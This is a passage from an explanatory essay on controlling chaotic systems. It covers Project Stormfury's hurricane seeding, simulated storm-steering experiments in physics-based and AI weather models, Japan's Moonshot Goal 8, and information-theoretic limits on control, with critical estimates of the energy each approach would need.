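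Debbie's history fits this cycle well. According to NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding*, a second eyewall formed on 19 August, between the two days of seeding, and the inner eyewall had almost disappeared by the last round on 20 August. The project hoped to create a new outer eyewall, so these observations would be expected whether the silver iodide worked or the cycle occurred naturally. NOAA's account of Debbie concludes that the changes could well have been natural, while its article on the 1947 storm says natural changes certainly explain Stormfury's successes.

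There were signs of this problem in 1969. The annual report noted that observers had seen double eyewalls in many storms, including Hurricane Donna in 1960. The researchers treated Debbie's double eyewall mainly as a question of where to aim the silver iodide.

The lack of supercooled water is a stronger objection, because it undermines the first step of the plan. Updrafts in hurricanes are generally weaker than in severe thunderstorms over land, so they carry less liquid water to the coldest levels. Black and Heymsfield (2002), in *Extra large particle images at 40,000 ft. in a hurricane eyewall*, give the usual view that supercooled water is scarce in the eyewall and almost absent below about −5°C. Most hurricanes therefore hold very little liquid water at −8°C or below, the temperatures cloud seeders look for.

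Some hurricanes may be exceptions. Black and Heymsfield point to Emily in 1987, which had lightning and updrafts of about 20 metres per second, both of which may indicate supercooled water at greater heights. A seeding project could look for such storms, but it would have even fewer candidates than Stormfury had, and it would still have to separate the effect of seeding from natural eyewall replacement.

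### The heat of a hurricane and the heat of seeding

According to Marquardt, Robert Sheets, a former director of the National Hurricane Center, likened the heat a hurricane releases each day to that of 400 hydrogen bombs of 20 megatons each. That is about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ joules, or an average of 390 trillion watts. Most of the heat comes from water vapour condensing into cloud and rain.

The project's own assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much heat seeding was meant to add. Gentry expected seeding to warm the air by 2°C every half-hour. In one simulation, the modeller Stanley Rosenthal applied this heating for ten hours to a ring roughly 20 to 50 kilometres from the storm's centre, between the 500- and 300-millibar levels. The ring contains about 13 billion tonnes of air, so warming it at this rate takes about 15 trillion watts, or 4% of the hurricane's total.

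Even this small share, 15 trillion watts, would require about 45,000 tonnes of water to freeze every second. Freezing a kilogram of water releases only 0.33 million joules, compared with about 2.5 million for condensing it. By Sheets's figure for total heat, the whole hurricane condenses about 155,000 tonnes a second. More than a quarter of that water would have to reach this one ring as supercooled liquid and freeze there only because of the seeding. If natural ice left only a tenth of the required liquid water available, seeding would add about 0.4% to the hurricane's heat.

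A small amount of heat could still matter if the storm amplified its effect. But Rosenthal and Moss found that the heating must last until a new eyewall forms, which suggests that brief heating would not be enough. Stormfury's seeding therefore had low control authority, and its operators knew of no way to compensate by getting the storm to amplify a small change.

### Why the evidence looked so strong

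Sheets also worked on Stormfury, and in the 1969 annual report he calculated how much Debbie should change a sceptic's mind. He compared two hypotheses. Under the first, seeding lowers the maximum wind by 10% on average. Under the second, it has no effect, and natural changes average zero. Both assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For an observed change of x per cent, the evidence favours the seeding hypothesis by a factor of

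exp{[x² − (x + 10)²] / (2 × 12²)}

Sheets rounded the first day's change to −30%, which gives a factor of 5.7. The second day's −15% gives a factor of 2.0, and their product is about 11.4. Someone who had thought the hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of the seeding hypothesis at 92%, and a sceptic who had started at 10% should now put it at 56%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that storms like Debbie would, on average, stay equally strong without seeding. Sheets based his curve on Atlantic hurricanes in general. The project preferred mature storms with well-formed eyewalls, and in 1969 it rejected Hurricane Inga partly because it was weak and had a poorly formed eyewall. Natural eyewall replacement is common in intense storms of this kind. If such storms weaken by 10% on average without seeding, both hypotheses predict the same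 changes. The factor is then 1 for any value of x, and even a large drop in wind speed gives the sceptic no reason to move from 10%.

Sheets acknowledged that considering only two hypotheses was a simplification. Repeating the experiment would not have removed the problem, because each natural eyewall replacement after a seeding would have counted as another success. The researchers needed to leave some comparable storms unseeded, preferably choosing them at random.

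Such a trial would have needed about 45 storms, half of them unseeded, to detect a 10% reduction reliably, based on Sheets's standard deviation of 12 points and the method used earlier for cloud seeding. At the rate of 34 eligible hurricanes in 16 years, that would have taken about 21 years, even if the aircraft had reached every one. After Debbie, Project STORMFURY's managers considered it "most urgent" to repeat the experiment in 1970, but they seeded only one more hurricane before the project ended.

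## Steering simulated storms with small pushes

Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by heating the clouds around the eyewall. Some meteorologists have since proposed using the atmosphere's instability, by pushing the air hours or days in advance at a place where a small disturbance should grow into the change they want. Nobody has redirected real weather this way. The evidence comes from computer models, and the results depend heavily on how much information the simulated controller has.

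### Hoffman's proposal

According to Time, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman had the idea in 1977, when he was a graduate student at MIT and had just learned about chaos theory. In *Controlling the Global Weather* (2002), he proposed steering the atmosphere with a series of small, precisely calculated changes. In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues base this idea on the fact that small differences grow exponentially in realistic forecast models.

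To find the right changes, Hoffman adapted a forecasting tool. Weather services use four-dimensional variational analysis (4D-Var) to find the smallest correction to a model's starting state that makes its forecast fit the latest measurements. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, in *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, replaced the measurements with a desired outcome. They simulated Hurricane Iniki, which killed six people in Hawaii in 1992, and searched for the smallest change that would put the storm about 100 kilometres further west six hours later. The program minimised

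J = Σ (change at the start)² + Σ (difference from the target after six hours)²

The sums cover temperature and horizontal wind at every grid point, scaled so that no variable dominates. In both cases, the simulated storm ended very close to its target. The distance between the controlled and uncontrolled storms appeared to grow exponentially during the six hours.

The model was crude, with grid points 40 kilometres apart and an artificially warm sea to keep the storm at hurricane strength. The calculated changes also covered a wide area. In one case they included widespread warming west of the storm and altered winds around 12 kilometres up, and no existing technology could produce either.

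*A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control* applied a similar method to Hurricane Andrew to find the smallest temperature changes that would minimise wind damage in southern Florida. The simulated storm weakened considerably, but the changes required a large amount of energy.

Hoffman and colleagues suggested that a longer lead time could make the pushes smaller. It also makes the forecast less reliable, which their method did not account for. They treated the uncontrolled simulation as reality, so the controller had the exact state of the atmosphere and a perfect forecast of what would happen without a push.

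In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) criticise most earlier research on storm modification for assuming a perfect forecast in this way, often for longer than anyone can predict the weather. Forecast errors grow along with the effect of a push, so an experiment that leaves them out cannot reliably identify small pushes that would work in practice. This objection is less serious for a six-hour push like the one in the Iniki simulation than for a push made a week ahead.

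### The control simulation experiment

In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced a test that takes away the controller's perfect knowledge. In a control simulation experiment, one run of a model stands in for the real world, and the controller can see it only through noisy observations. They used Lorenz's three-variable model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

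Here x is the strength of the convection, while y and z describe horizontal and vertical temperature differences. The goal was to keep the state on one of the attractor's two lobes, often called the wings of a butterfly. The procedure has six steps:

1. Start a run of the model, called the nature run, to represent the real world.
2. Measure the nature run at regular intervals, adding a random error to each measurement.
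3. Estimate the present state by data assimilation, which combines the new measurements with the model's forecast. This produces an ensemble of slightly different estimates.
4. Run every member of the ensemble forward for a chosen look-ahead time and check whether any of them crosses to the other wing.
5. If none crosses, do nothing. If some cross and others stay, choose one of each and subtract the present state of the one that crosses from that of the one that stays. The difference gives the direction of the push.
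6. Scale this difference down to the permitted size, add it to the nature run and return to step 2.

Miyoshi and Sun kept the system on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time when they looked far enough ahead. Looking further ahead helps because small differences in this model double about once per circuit of a wing. A push made five circuits before an unwanted switch therefore grows about 32-fold, compared with about twofold for a push made one circuit before.

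The pushes could be smaller than 3% of the error in an observation. A single push of that size would have an unpredictable result, but this controller kept measuring and correcting. It also combined many observations to get a better estimate of the state than any one of them could give.

Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, tried to reduce the number of pushes. Their controller pushed only when it calculated that small differences were growing faster than a threshold rate. It kept the same model on one wing for 2,000 time steps and pushed at only 201 of them. Those 2,000 steps cover about 26 doubling times, so the controller still made nearly eight pushes per doubling time.

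Liu and colleagues report that almost every push used less than 0.03% of the system's energy. They define energy as the square of the state's size, so a push with 0.03% of the energy is about 1.7% of the state's size. That is still small, but the controller could push all three variables directly, which nobody can do with the atmosphere.

Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* quotes Miyoshi and Sun as wanting to "control the weather within its natural variability", for instance by moving a storm so that its rain does less damage. Several groups have since run control simulation experiments, but Sawada and colleagues knew of no published experiment before theirs that used a realistic model of the atmosphere.

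### Weakening a simulated cyclone hour by hour

Sawada and colleagues used Ensemble Kalman Control to weaken a simulated tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes and typhoons). The method builds on the ensemble Kalman filter, a common form of data assimilation that uses an ensemble of simulations to estimate which variables tend to change together. If simulations with higher humidity in one place also have stronger winds in another, the filter can use a wind measurement from the second place to correct the humidity estimate for the first.

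Ensemble Kalman Control first uses the filter in the normal way, to estimate the present state from observations. It then treats the desired outcome as if it were an observation from the future. Suppose that ensemble members with drier air in a certain place tend to have a weaker storm an hour later. "Observing" a weaker storm then makes the filter lower its estimate of the humidity there, and the controller removes that much vapour from the nature run. The calculation minimises

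J = ½(x − x̄)ᵀP⁻¹(x − x̄) + ½(r − h)²/R

where

- x is the state after the push, and x̄ is the best estimate of the state before it;
- P describes the uncertainty of that estimate;
- h is the storm's central pressure in the forecast one hour ahead, and r is the target pressure;
- R determines how strictly the controller pursues the target.

The first term keeps the push small and the second brings the storm closer to the target, much as in Hoffman's calculation.

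The simulated storm developed in a square 2,000 kilometres wide with grid points 5 kilometres apart. The researchers created 101 slightly different starting states, chose one at random as the nature run and used the other 100 as the ensemble. After giving the storm time to develop and the state estimates time to settle, they let the controller intervene once an hour for 72 hours. The storm's central pressure was about 955 hectopascals (hPa) in the lowest layer of the model. The target was 960 hPa, since a higher central pressure generally means a weaker storm.

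The controller could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer within 500 kilometres of the eye. A cut-off between 0 and 1 limited the number of places it changed. At 0, it made every push it had calculated. At higher settings, it made only the pushes whose size relative to the local uncertainty was close to the largest.

The storm weakened by a similar amount at cut-offs of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.925, although the effect took longer to appear at the higher settings. The method failed at 0.95, the sparsest setting. In the sparser successful runs, the controller removed vapour about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. Less water then condensed in the eyewall and released less heat, which slowed the winds.

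Each intervention removed about 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram of air in roughly the lowest 500 metres. Sawada and colleagues conclude that the area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in a study of artificial ocean cooling. But a layer of air 500 metres deep over 1,000 square kilometres weighs nearly 600 million tonnes, so each hourly intervention would remove almost 300,000 tonnes of vapour. Condensing that much vapour every hour would release heat at about 200 billion watts. This is about 0.05% of the hurricane heat that Robert Sheets described, but it is far beyond any equipment that operators now have.

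Sawada and colleagues suggest using a surface film to reduce evaporation from the sea. Their push corresponds to reducing evaporation by 25 to 50%, and such films have cut it by up to 50% under idealised conditions. Nobody knows how well a film would work on the open ocean, and operators would have to keep moving it as the target area circled the storm.

The controller also had much better measurements than any forecaster has. It received wind, temperature and humidity readings from about a million points every hour, with temperature errors of only 0.1°C. Its forecasts used the same model as the nature run, so they had no model error. The experiment used a single nature run, and the researchers left the method's success rate to later work. The difference between success at 0.925 and failure at 0.95 could therefore be partly due to chance.

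It is also unclear how much of the result is due to chaos. Small differences have little time to grow in a one-hour forecast, and removing vapour 72 times could weaken a storm simply by depriving it of moisture. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the same total amount of vapour from random places at the same distance from the eye.

### Weather Jiu-Jitsu

A group at Arizona State University has proposed pushing the air currents that steer a storm days ahead of time. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) describes a strategy of "small, precisely timed perturbations". Upmanu Lall explains the name in ASU News' *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (2026). A jiu-jitsu fighter uses the opponent's strength, and the group hopes to use the jet stream's energy by pushing it gently where it is unstable.

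The group tested the idea in Aurora, a Microsoft AI forecasting model trained on past weather records. Aurora predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours. The researchers changed the model's atmospheric state once, several days before each event peaked, and compared the result with an unchanged forecast.

| Event | Reported change in the simulation |
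|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Track shifted by about 322 km |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | Extreme cold reduced by about 10°C |
| Atmospheric river, 2022 | Transport of water vapour reduced by about 5% |

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring extreme rain. The essay reports the result for atmospheric rivers only under favourable upstream conditions. *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026), a conference abstract, also reports a lower peak at landfall and slower rain accumulation in a case study.

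To choose where to push, the group calculated the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring parcels of air separate over a fixed period:

Λ = (1/τ) · ln(final separation / initial separation)

For example, if two parcels end up eight times as far apart after two days, the value is about 1.04 per day. It is negative where parcels move closer together.

In the Sandy experiment described in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026), a push at three places around the Caribbean initially moved the simulated storm by 50 kilometres or less. The tracks with and without the push almost met again after 108 hours, and after 120 hours they were 36 kilometres apart. Sandy was then entering a region where a small difference in position determined whether a trough of low pressure would pull it towards New Jersey. Over the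 next 48 hours the gap grew to 323 kilometres, and the pushed storm moved out to sea.

The gap grew ninefold in two days, a doubling time of about 15 hours. The group hopes to exploit sensitive moments like this. But the exponent was negative throughout the tropical Atlantic, so the places they chose were not themselves unstable. They picked places where it was least negative, hoping to find boundaries between the currents that steered the storm.

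Pushes at five sets of random places moved the storm by 30 to 135 kilometres, with an average of 98. Pushes at the chosen places moved it more than three times as far as that average. However, three other ways of using the exponent moved the storm by only 92, 55 and 27 kilometres, all less than the random average. The researchers take the first two results as evidence that the method needs the right direction in time and the right altitude. Because the test used only one hurricane, it is hard to tell whether this explanation is right or the choice of places was lucky.

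### How large the pushes were

Huang and colleagues give the warming in their three experiments as 6.7 to 10.4°C at two or three places. They call the pushes small and localised, but do not give their area in the essay. Even one cubic kilometre of air takes a lot of energy to warm by 8°C. It weighs about a billion kilograms near the ground, and a kilogram of air needs 1,004 joules per degree:

10⁹ kg × 1,004 J/(kg·°C) × 8°C ≈ 8 × 10¹² J

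Eight trillion joules is the energy of nearly two kilotons of TNT.

In the detailed Sandy paper, the researchers applied their pushes in three circles, each with a radius of 300 kilometres and with a combined area of about 850,000 square kilometres, larger than Texas. The warming that produced the 323-kilometre shift was also larger than in the essay. It averaged 21.0°C at a pressure of 925 hPa (about 800 metres up), 17.0°C at 850 hPa and 12.7°C at 700 hPa (about 3 kilometres up).

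The layer of air between the highest and lowest of these levels has a volume of about two million cubic kilometres and a mass of about 2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Warming it by an average of 16°C takes

2 × 10¹⁵ kg × 1,004 J/(kg·°C) × 16°C ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ J

This is about as much heat as Sheets's hurricane releases in a day. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers warmed only grid cells with a relative humidity above 75%. Warming only the 700 hPa level moved the storm almost as far, 303 kilometres, and would take roughly 40% of the heat. Either way, the push is comparable to the storm's own energy.

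Smaller pushes had much less effect. In the next table, the efficiency largely determines how much of the water vapour the simulated seeding freezes.

| Radius of each circle | Efficiency | Shift in Sandy's track |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 60% | 323 km |
| 300 km | 30% | 121 km |
| 300 km | 10% | 9 km |
| 100 km | 60% | 18 km |
| 10 km | 60% | 0 km |

Aurora's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, so it cannot properly represent a circle with a 10-kilometre radius. In the other rows, the shift shrank much faster than the push. Cutting the efficiency to a sixth cut the shift to about a thirty-fifth. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* calls 10% "near-realistic" and estimates that the main push is about a thousand times what cloud seeding can achieve. It describes its results as a theoretical sensitivity analysis and does not claim to offer an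 operational method.

Even that comparison may overstate what cloud seeding can do. The simulated push represents silver iodide turning vapour into ice, which requires temperatures of −5°C or lower, but the air below 3 kilometres over the Caribbean is well above freezing. Operators would need another way to produce the push, and the paper leaves open whether any technology could reach the necessary scale.

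The essay's claim that control takes less than 2% of a system's energy comes from models with three variables. Those models define energy as the square of the state's size, so 2% of the energy allows a push of up to 14% of the state's size. The figure also can't be used to estimate how much energy it would take to redirect a hurricane.

A related experiment used less extreme warming of about 2.5°C, applied at 50 places across the Pacific, one at a time. Sandy's track moved by no more than about 30 kilometres on average, and the largest shift was about 160 kilometres. These pushes were still enormous by practical standards, since each warmed a region more than a thousand kilometres across.

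### Whether learned models respond correctly

Aurora estimates the effect of a push from past weather, whereas a conventional weather model calculates it from the laws of physics. Aurora's training data probably contain no case of a circle of air 600 kilometres wide suddenly warming by 21°C while its relative humidity falls from about 86% to 17%. Aurora also does not enforce the conservation of energy or mass. The Sandy paper acknowledges both problems and advises caution in interpreting the results.

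Tests of other learned models give some reason for confidence. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added artificial disturbances to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts, and a disturbance in the jet stream grew into a realistic storm. Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model had learned realistic physics.

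Tobias Selz and George Craig studied how small disturbances grow in the same model, Pangu-Weather, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). Tiny errors grow very quickly at first in physics-based models, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. Disturbances about as large as the errors in today's measurements grew in a broadly realistic way. A learned model may therefore be useful for studying moderate pushes, but unreliable for the tiny ones that would make weather control practical.

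One of the Sandy experiments suggests that large pushes can cause trouble too. The researchers warmed three places in the North Pacific 144 hours into the forecast, when Sandy was already off the US East Coast. The storm's position shifted by 223 kilometres at that same step, although the nearest warmed place was 5,400 kilometres away. A day later the shift had reached 617 kilometres, the largest in the study.

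The paper attributes this to the extreme sensitivity of the storm's position at that moment. Sensitivity can make a disturbance grow quickly once it arrives, but it does not explain how the disturbance could cross 5,400 kilometres almost instantly and move a hurricane. An error in Aurora's response or in the program that tracked the storm seems more likely. Repeating the experiment in a physics-based model would help show which part of the result is real.

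### How far ahead anyone can aim

The smaller a push is, the longer its effect takes to grow. RealClimate (2005) illustrates this with two runs of a climate model, the second with a tiny change. The runs still looked much the same on day 4. The differences were growing exponentially around day 15 and had stopped growing by day 31. An operator who relies on a very tiny push would therefore have to wait weeks, and would need a forecast that stays useful for that long.

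Lorenz's argument that errors grow faster at smaller scales implies that there may be a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however fine the measurements. Researchers commonly put this limit at about two weeks for day-to-day weather, and current models fall somewhat short of it. Huang (2026) found that Aurora gave useful guidance on extreme events up to about 7 to 10 days ahead. At 14 to 21 days, it still had some skill at predicting the large-scale circulation but badly underestimated the intensity of extremes.

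In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit by adjusting the starting states of forecasts made with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. The adjustments reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained skilful beyond 30 days.

Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to find the adjustments, so these were not real forecasts. When they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, at four days. Some of the adjustments therefore compensated for GraphCast's faults. Selz and Craig's finding that tiny errors grow too slowly in Pangu-Weather is another reason for caution, because a model with this fault makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The experiment shows that better starting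 states could improve forecasts considerably, but it does not refute Lorenz's argument.

Forecasts reach only a limited time ahead, which limits how much a push can grow while its effect remains predictable. If errors in the position of a large weather system double every three days, a push grows about tenfold in ten days. To move a storm by 300 kilometres in that time, operators would first have to move it by about 30. A smaller push could be enough at an unusually sensitive moment, such as Hurricane Sandy's turn towards the coast, but operators would also have to predict that moment.

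In the Sandy simulation, the outcome depended on an offset of 36 kilometres on day 5. Aurora's average error in a hurricane's position is already 20 to 60 kilometres one to three days ahead, so an operator making a single push a week before landfall could not know which side of the dividing line the storm would pass on. The direction matters because the Pacific push moved the simulated storm west, further inland, instead of out to sea. Repeated measurements and corrections could reduce the risk. Huang and colleagues include them in their long-term plan, but their essay's experiments used only single pushes.

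### Japan's Moonshot Goal 8

Japan has the most ambitious public programme for this kind of research, Moonshot Goal 8. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) says the programme aims to control the weather so that society is safe from extreme wind and rain by 2050. By 2030, researchers are supposed to show in computer simulations that realistic interventions can reduce the damage from typhoons and extreme rain, and to test those interventions in experiments.

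One Goal 8 project hopes to reduce torrential rain by seeding clouds over the sea before their moisture reaches land. It would add so many ice-forming particles that the crystals compete for water and stay small. The project's leader told Chiba University that simulations suggest a possible reduction of 10 to 20%, but that intervening is almost impossible once torrential rain has begun.

The project ran its first outdoor test in January 2026. Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations*, describe how an aircraft released dry ice over Toyama Bay on four days. For safety, they limited the amount to 30 kilograms, less than Project Cirrus dropped into the hurricane of 1947. Before the flights, they held two public briefings and ran simulations with two cloud models. The simulations indicated that this amount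 was unlikely to substantially affect the snowfall.

The test therefore could not show whether seeding changes a storm, and Kotsuki and colleagues do not claim that it did. They wanted to see whether a team on the ground could identify a suitable cloud and guide an aircraft to it in time. On 13 January, a satellite image taken at 11:00 showed a growing cloud. The image reached the team at about 11:05, and they described the target to the crew by satellite phone because the aircraft had no internet connection. The crew began seeding at 11:15 and finished three and a half minutes later. The cloud began to dissipate at about 11:20 and had almost disappeared by 11:25. The researchers attribute this to the cloud's natural development.

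The cloud lasted only about 20 minutes, and 15 of those passed between the satellite measurement and the first release of dry ice. That left no time to measure the effect and adjust the seeding, so the intervention would have been open-loop even with far more dry ice. Kotsuki and colleagues want to reduce the delay with faster data delivery and AI forecasts of individual clouds. They also call for larger, carefully controlled releases to test whether heavy seeding can suppress or redistribute intense rain.

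## What separates the successes from the failures

The team over Toyama Bay had little dry ice, no time to adjust its aim and no untreated copy of the cloud for comparison. Most attempts to steer the atmosphere have had several such handicaps at once, so it is hard to tell which matters most. It helps to compare them with attempts to control the heart, the tokamak and the laboratory devices, especially where researchers tried two methods on the same system.

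### The seven cases side by side

The heart and the plasma interior each have two rows in the table because researchers used two very different methods on them. "Est." marks a rough estimate. The table doesn't give the number of unstable directions for a real heart or storm because researchers know it only very roughly.

| Case and goal | Unstable directions | Doubling time | Measurements and corrections per doubling time | Control authority | Quality of the model | Repeat trials | Result |
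|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetoelastic ribbon: hold an exact orbit | 1 | 1–2 s (est.) | 1–2 (est.) | High near the orbit | Good, fitted to the ribbon's own motion | Over 200,000 cycles | Held for 64 hours |
| Heart, one electrode: make the rhythm regular | Many (est.) | 0.1 s (est.) | About 1 (est.) | Low beyond the electrode | Poor | 80 trials in two sheep | Noticeable slowing in 1 trial |
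| Heart, field pulses: end fibrillation | Many at the start, none in the quiet state | 0.1 s (est.) | None | High | Rough, mainly the dominant frequency | Many, since fibrillation can be restarted | Often works in animals, not yet in clinical use |
| Plasma boundary: hold a shape | 1 | 0.5–4.6 ms | 5–46 on TCV | High | Good | Many discharges | Errors of about 1–2 cm |
| Tearing modes: stay in stable conditions | None before onset, few after (est.) | Unknown, warnings of 200–300 ms | Unknown | Moderate | Learned from past discharges | 7 discharges in two experiments | 5 successes |
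| Plasma turbulence: reduce average heat loss | Very many (est.) | 20 µs (est.) | None | High | Incomplete | Routine | Energy held about twice as long |
| Cloud seeding: add precipitation over a season | Very many (est.) | Under an hour (est.) | None | Low | Good for ice growth, poor for natural snowfall | 118 cases in Wyoming, 206 in Israel 4 | Makes snow in suitable clouds, seasonal gain uncertain |
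| Hurricane seeding: weaken the wind | Very many (est.) | Hours to days (est.) | Wind measured, seeding not corrected | Low, 0.4–4% of the storm's heat (est.) | Poor | 8 days in 4 hurricanes | No demonstrated effect |
| Simulated storms: move or weaken a storm | Very many (est.) | 15 hours to 3 days | None for single pushes, 15 or more for hourly ones (est.) | High in the simulation, very low in practice | Perfect by assumption, or learned | A few simulated events | Large changes, in simulation only |

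### How many bits a controller needs

Control theory sets a minimum on the information a controller must receive, which helps explain why the number of unstable directions matters. The result, known as the data-rate theorem, applies to linear systems, in which a deviation along each direction multiplies by a fixed factor at every step. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit it to Nair and Evans and give it as

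R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|

Here R is the number of bits the controller receives per step, and the ηᵢ are the growth factors of the unstable directions. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a system has one unstable direction, deviations along it double at every step, and the controller knows the state to within 1 centimetre. One step later the uncertainty is 2 centimetres. With one bit of information, the controller can identify which half of that range contains the state, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 centimetre. Any new disturbance adds to the uncertainty, so the controller needs more than one bit per step. With a thousand such directions, it needs more than 1,000 bits per step.

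In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) found the smallest number of messages needed to stabilize a system with one unstable direction and random disturbances. If deviations grow by a factor *a* at each step, the controller needs a choice of ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 messages per step, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down. Any factor from 1 up to but not including 2 requires two messages, or one bit, while a factor of exactly 2 requires three.

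The minimum rate prevents a runaway but does not give accurate control. If no disturbance is larger than B, one bit per step can keep the deviation within B/(1 − a/2). For a = 1.9, the growth factor in the earlier logistic-map example, that limit is 20B. With four bits per step, enough for sixteen messages, the limit falls to B/(1 − a/16), or about 1.1B.

In continuous time, the theorem requires more than one bit per doubling time for each unstable direction. At the fastest growth rate on TCV, this is about 2,000 bits a second. The learned controller received 92 readings 10,000 times a second. Even a thousand directions in which deviations double every 20 microseconds would require about 50 million bits a second, which an ordinary network cable can carry.

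The amount of data is therefore rarely the obstacle. The data have to describe the unstable directions, which usually requires sensors in many places, and the actuators have to correct each of those directions. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of a correction, because the model that Kostina and colleagues use lets the controller subtract any amount from the deviation. A real system with weak actuators can still fail when its controller has all the information it needs.

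Chaotic systems are nonlinear, but they behave almost linearly near a chosen orbit. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. The simple sum applies to holding it at a point. An operator who only wants to change an average may need much less information.

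### What each measured bit can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a limit that covers open-loop interventions as well as feedback. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

where ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measurement, and I is the information the controller gains about the state, in bits. Each bit of measurement can therefore improve on open-loop control by at most one bit.

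A simple example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. A controller that can only flip the switch or leave it alone achieves nothing without checking its position, because the switch remains equally likely to be on or off. If the controller checks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch is off.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the bound to the OGY method on the logistic map. Every parameter setting they allow makes nearby states diverge, so open-loop control only increases the uncertainty about the state. At r = 3.9, where differences grow about 1.6-fold per step on average, a controller has to gain at least about 0.7 bits of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. In their simulations, the OGY method needed more than this minimum.

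The bound treats the state as a random draw from a probability distribution and counts only what the controller learns about it before acting. It is an upper limit, because a controller with weak actuators may be unable to use what it learns. Reducing entropy is necessary for control but does not guarantee a good outcome, since a hurricane held on course for a city would also have low entropy.

The open-loop term can be large. Field pulses in the heart, for example, remove a lot of uncertainty without measurement of the waves, because many wave patterns end in the same quiet state.

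### Testing the rival explanations

Engineers routinely control the position of a plasma, and nobody has steered a weather system, even though a vertical displacement in TCV can double about 500 million times faster than an error in the position of a low-pressure system. Speed is therefore the easiest explanation to reject. Weather even allows more measurements per doubling time. Measuring every six hours would give twelve in the three days the position error takes to double, compared with about five on TCV at its fastest growth rate. Speed does rule out some targets, such as individual eddies in a plasma or a cloud that lasts only 20 minutes.

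The number of unstable directions explains more. Operators reliably control the ribbon and the plasma boundary, which each have one unstable direction, while one electrode almost never controlled a fibrillating heart. But field pulses work on the same kind of tissue, and strong heating reduces turbulence in a plasma with very many unstable directions. The pulses aim for a stable state and the heating for a stable average, even though the waves in the tissue and the eddies in the plasma are unstable. Many unstable directions are therefore an obstacle mainly when an operator has to correct each one.

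Poor measurement hurt Project Stormfury, whose researchers did not know how little supercooled water hurricanes contain. Better measurements would have exposed this flaw in the plan but would not have made the plan work. In the simulation by Sawada and colleagues, the controller had far better measurements than any forecaster has, yet the pushes it used were still far beyond what existing equipment can deliver. Better measurement would let an operator push earlier and more gently, but only as far ahead as forecasts remain useful.

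A lack of repeat trials explains why some results are uncertain, but not why large effects are missing. If single cases scatter by 50%, the average over Wyoming's 118 cases has a standard error of about 4.6%. A true increase of 50% would have been easy to detect, at more than ten standard errors from zero. Repetition also helps researchers improve their control of a system. They could learn from thousands of ribbon cycles and plasma discharges, but from only eight days of hurricane seeding.

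Weak actuators are the explanation that best fits the table. In all the clear successes, operators could strongly change the quantity they wanted to control, while in the attempts on real weather they could change it only weakly. The two heart methods support this explanation, because a single electrode affected only nearby tissue, whereas the field pulses acted throughout the heart. When researchers weakened only the push in the Hurricane Sandy simulation, the storm's track shifted far less. However, this is just one storm, in a model that may respond unrealistically.

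An actuator does not have to be powerful in absolute terms. Small burns kept the ISEE-3 spacecraft in its orbit because accurate tracking let controllers correct each deviation while it was still small.

The successes fall into two groups. Some operators tracked a few unstable directions closely and corrected each deviation before it became too large for the actuator. Others pushed the whole system strongly towards a state or an average that it could then maintain, and needed little measurement. People who tried to change real weather used weak pushes and did not adjust them.

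### A separate check: drag along a wall

These cases suggested the pattern, so an independent test needs a different case, such as drag in turbulent flow along a wall. *Reinforcement-learning-based control of turbulent channel flows at high Reynolds numbers* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) cites estimates that wall friction causes about half of an aircraft's total resistance and nearly all of the resistance in a pipeline. Eddies near the wall cause much of this friction by carrying fast fluid to the surface.

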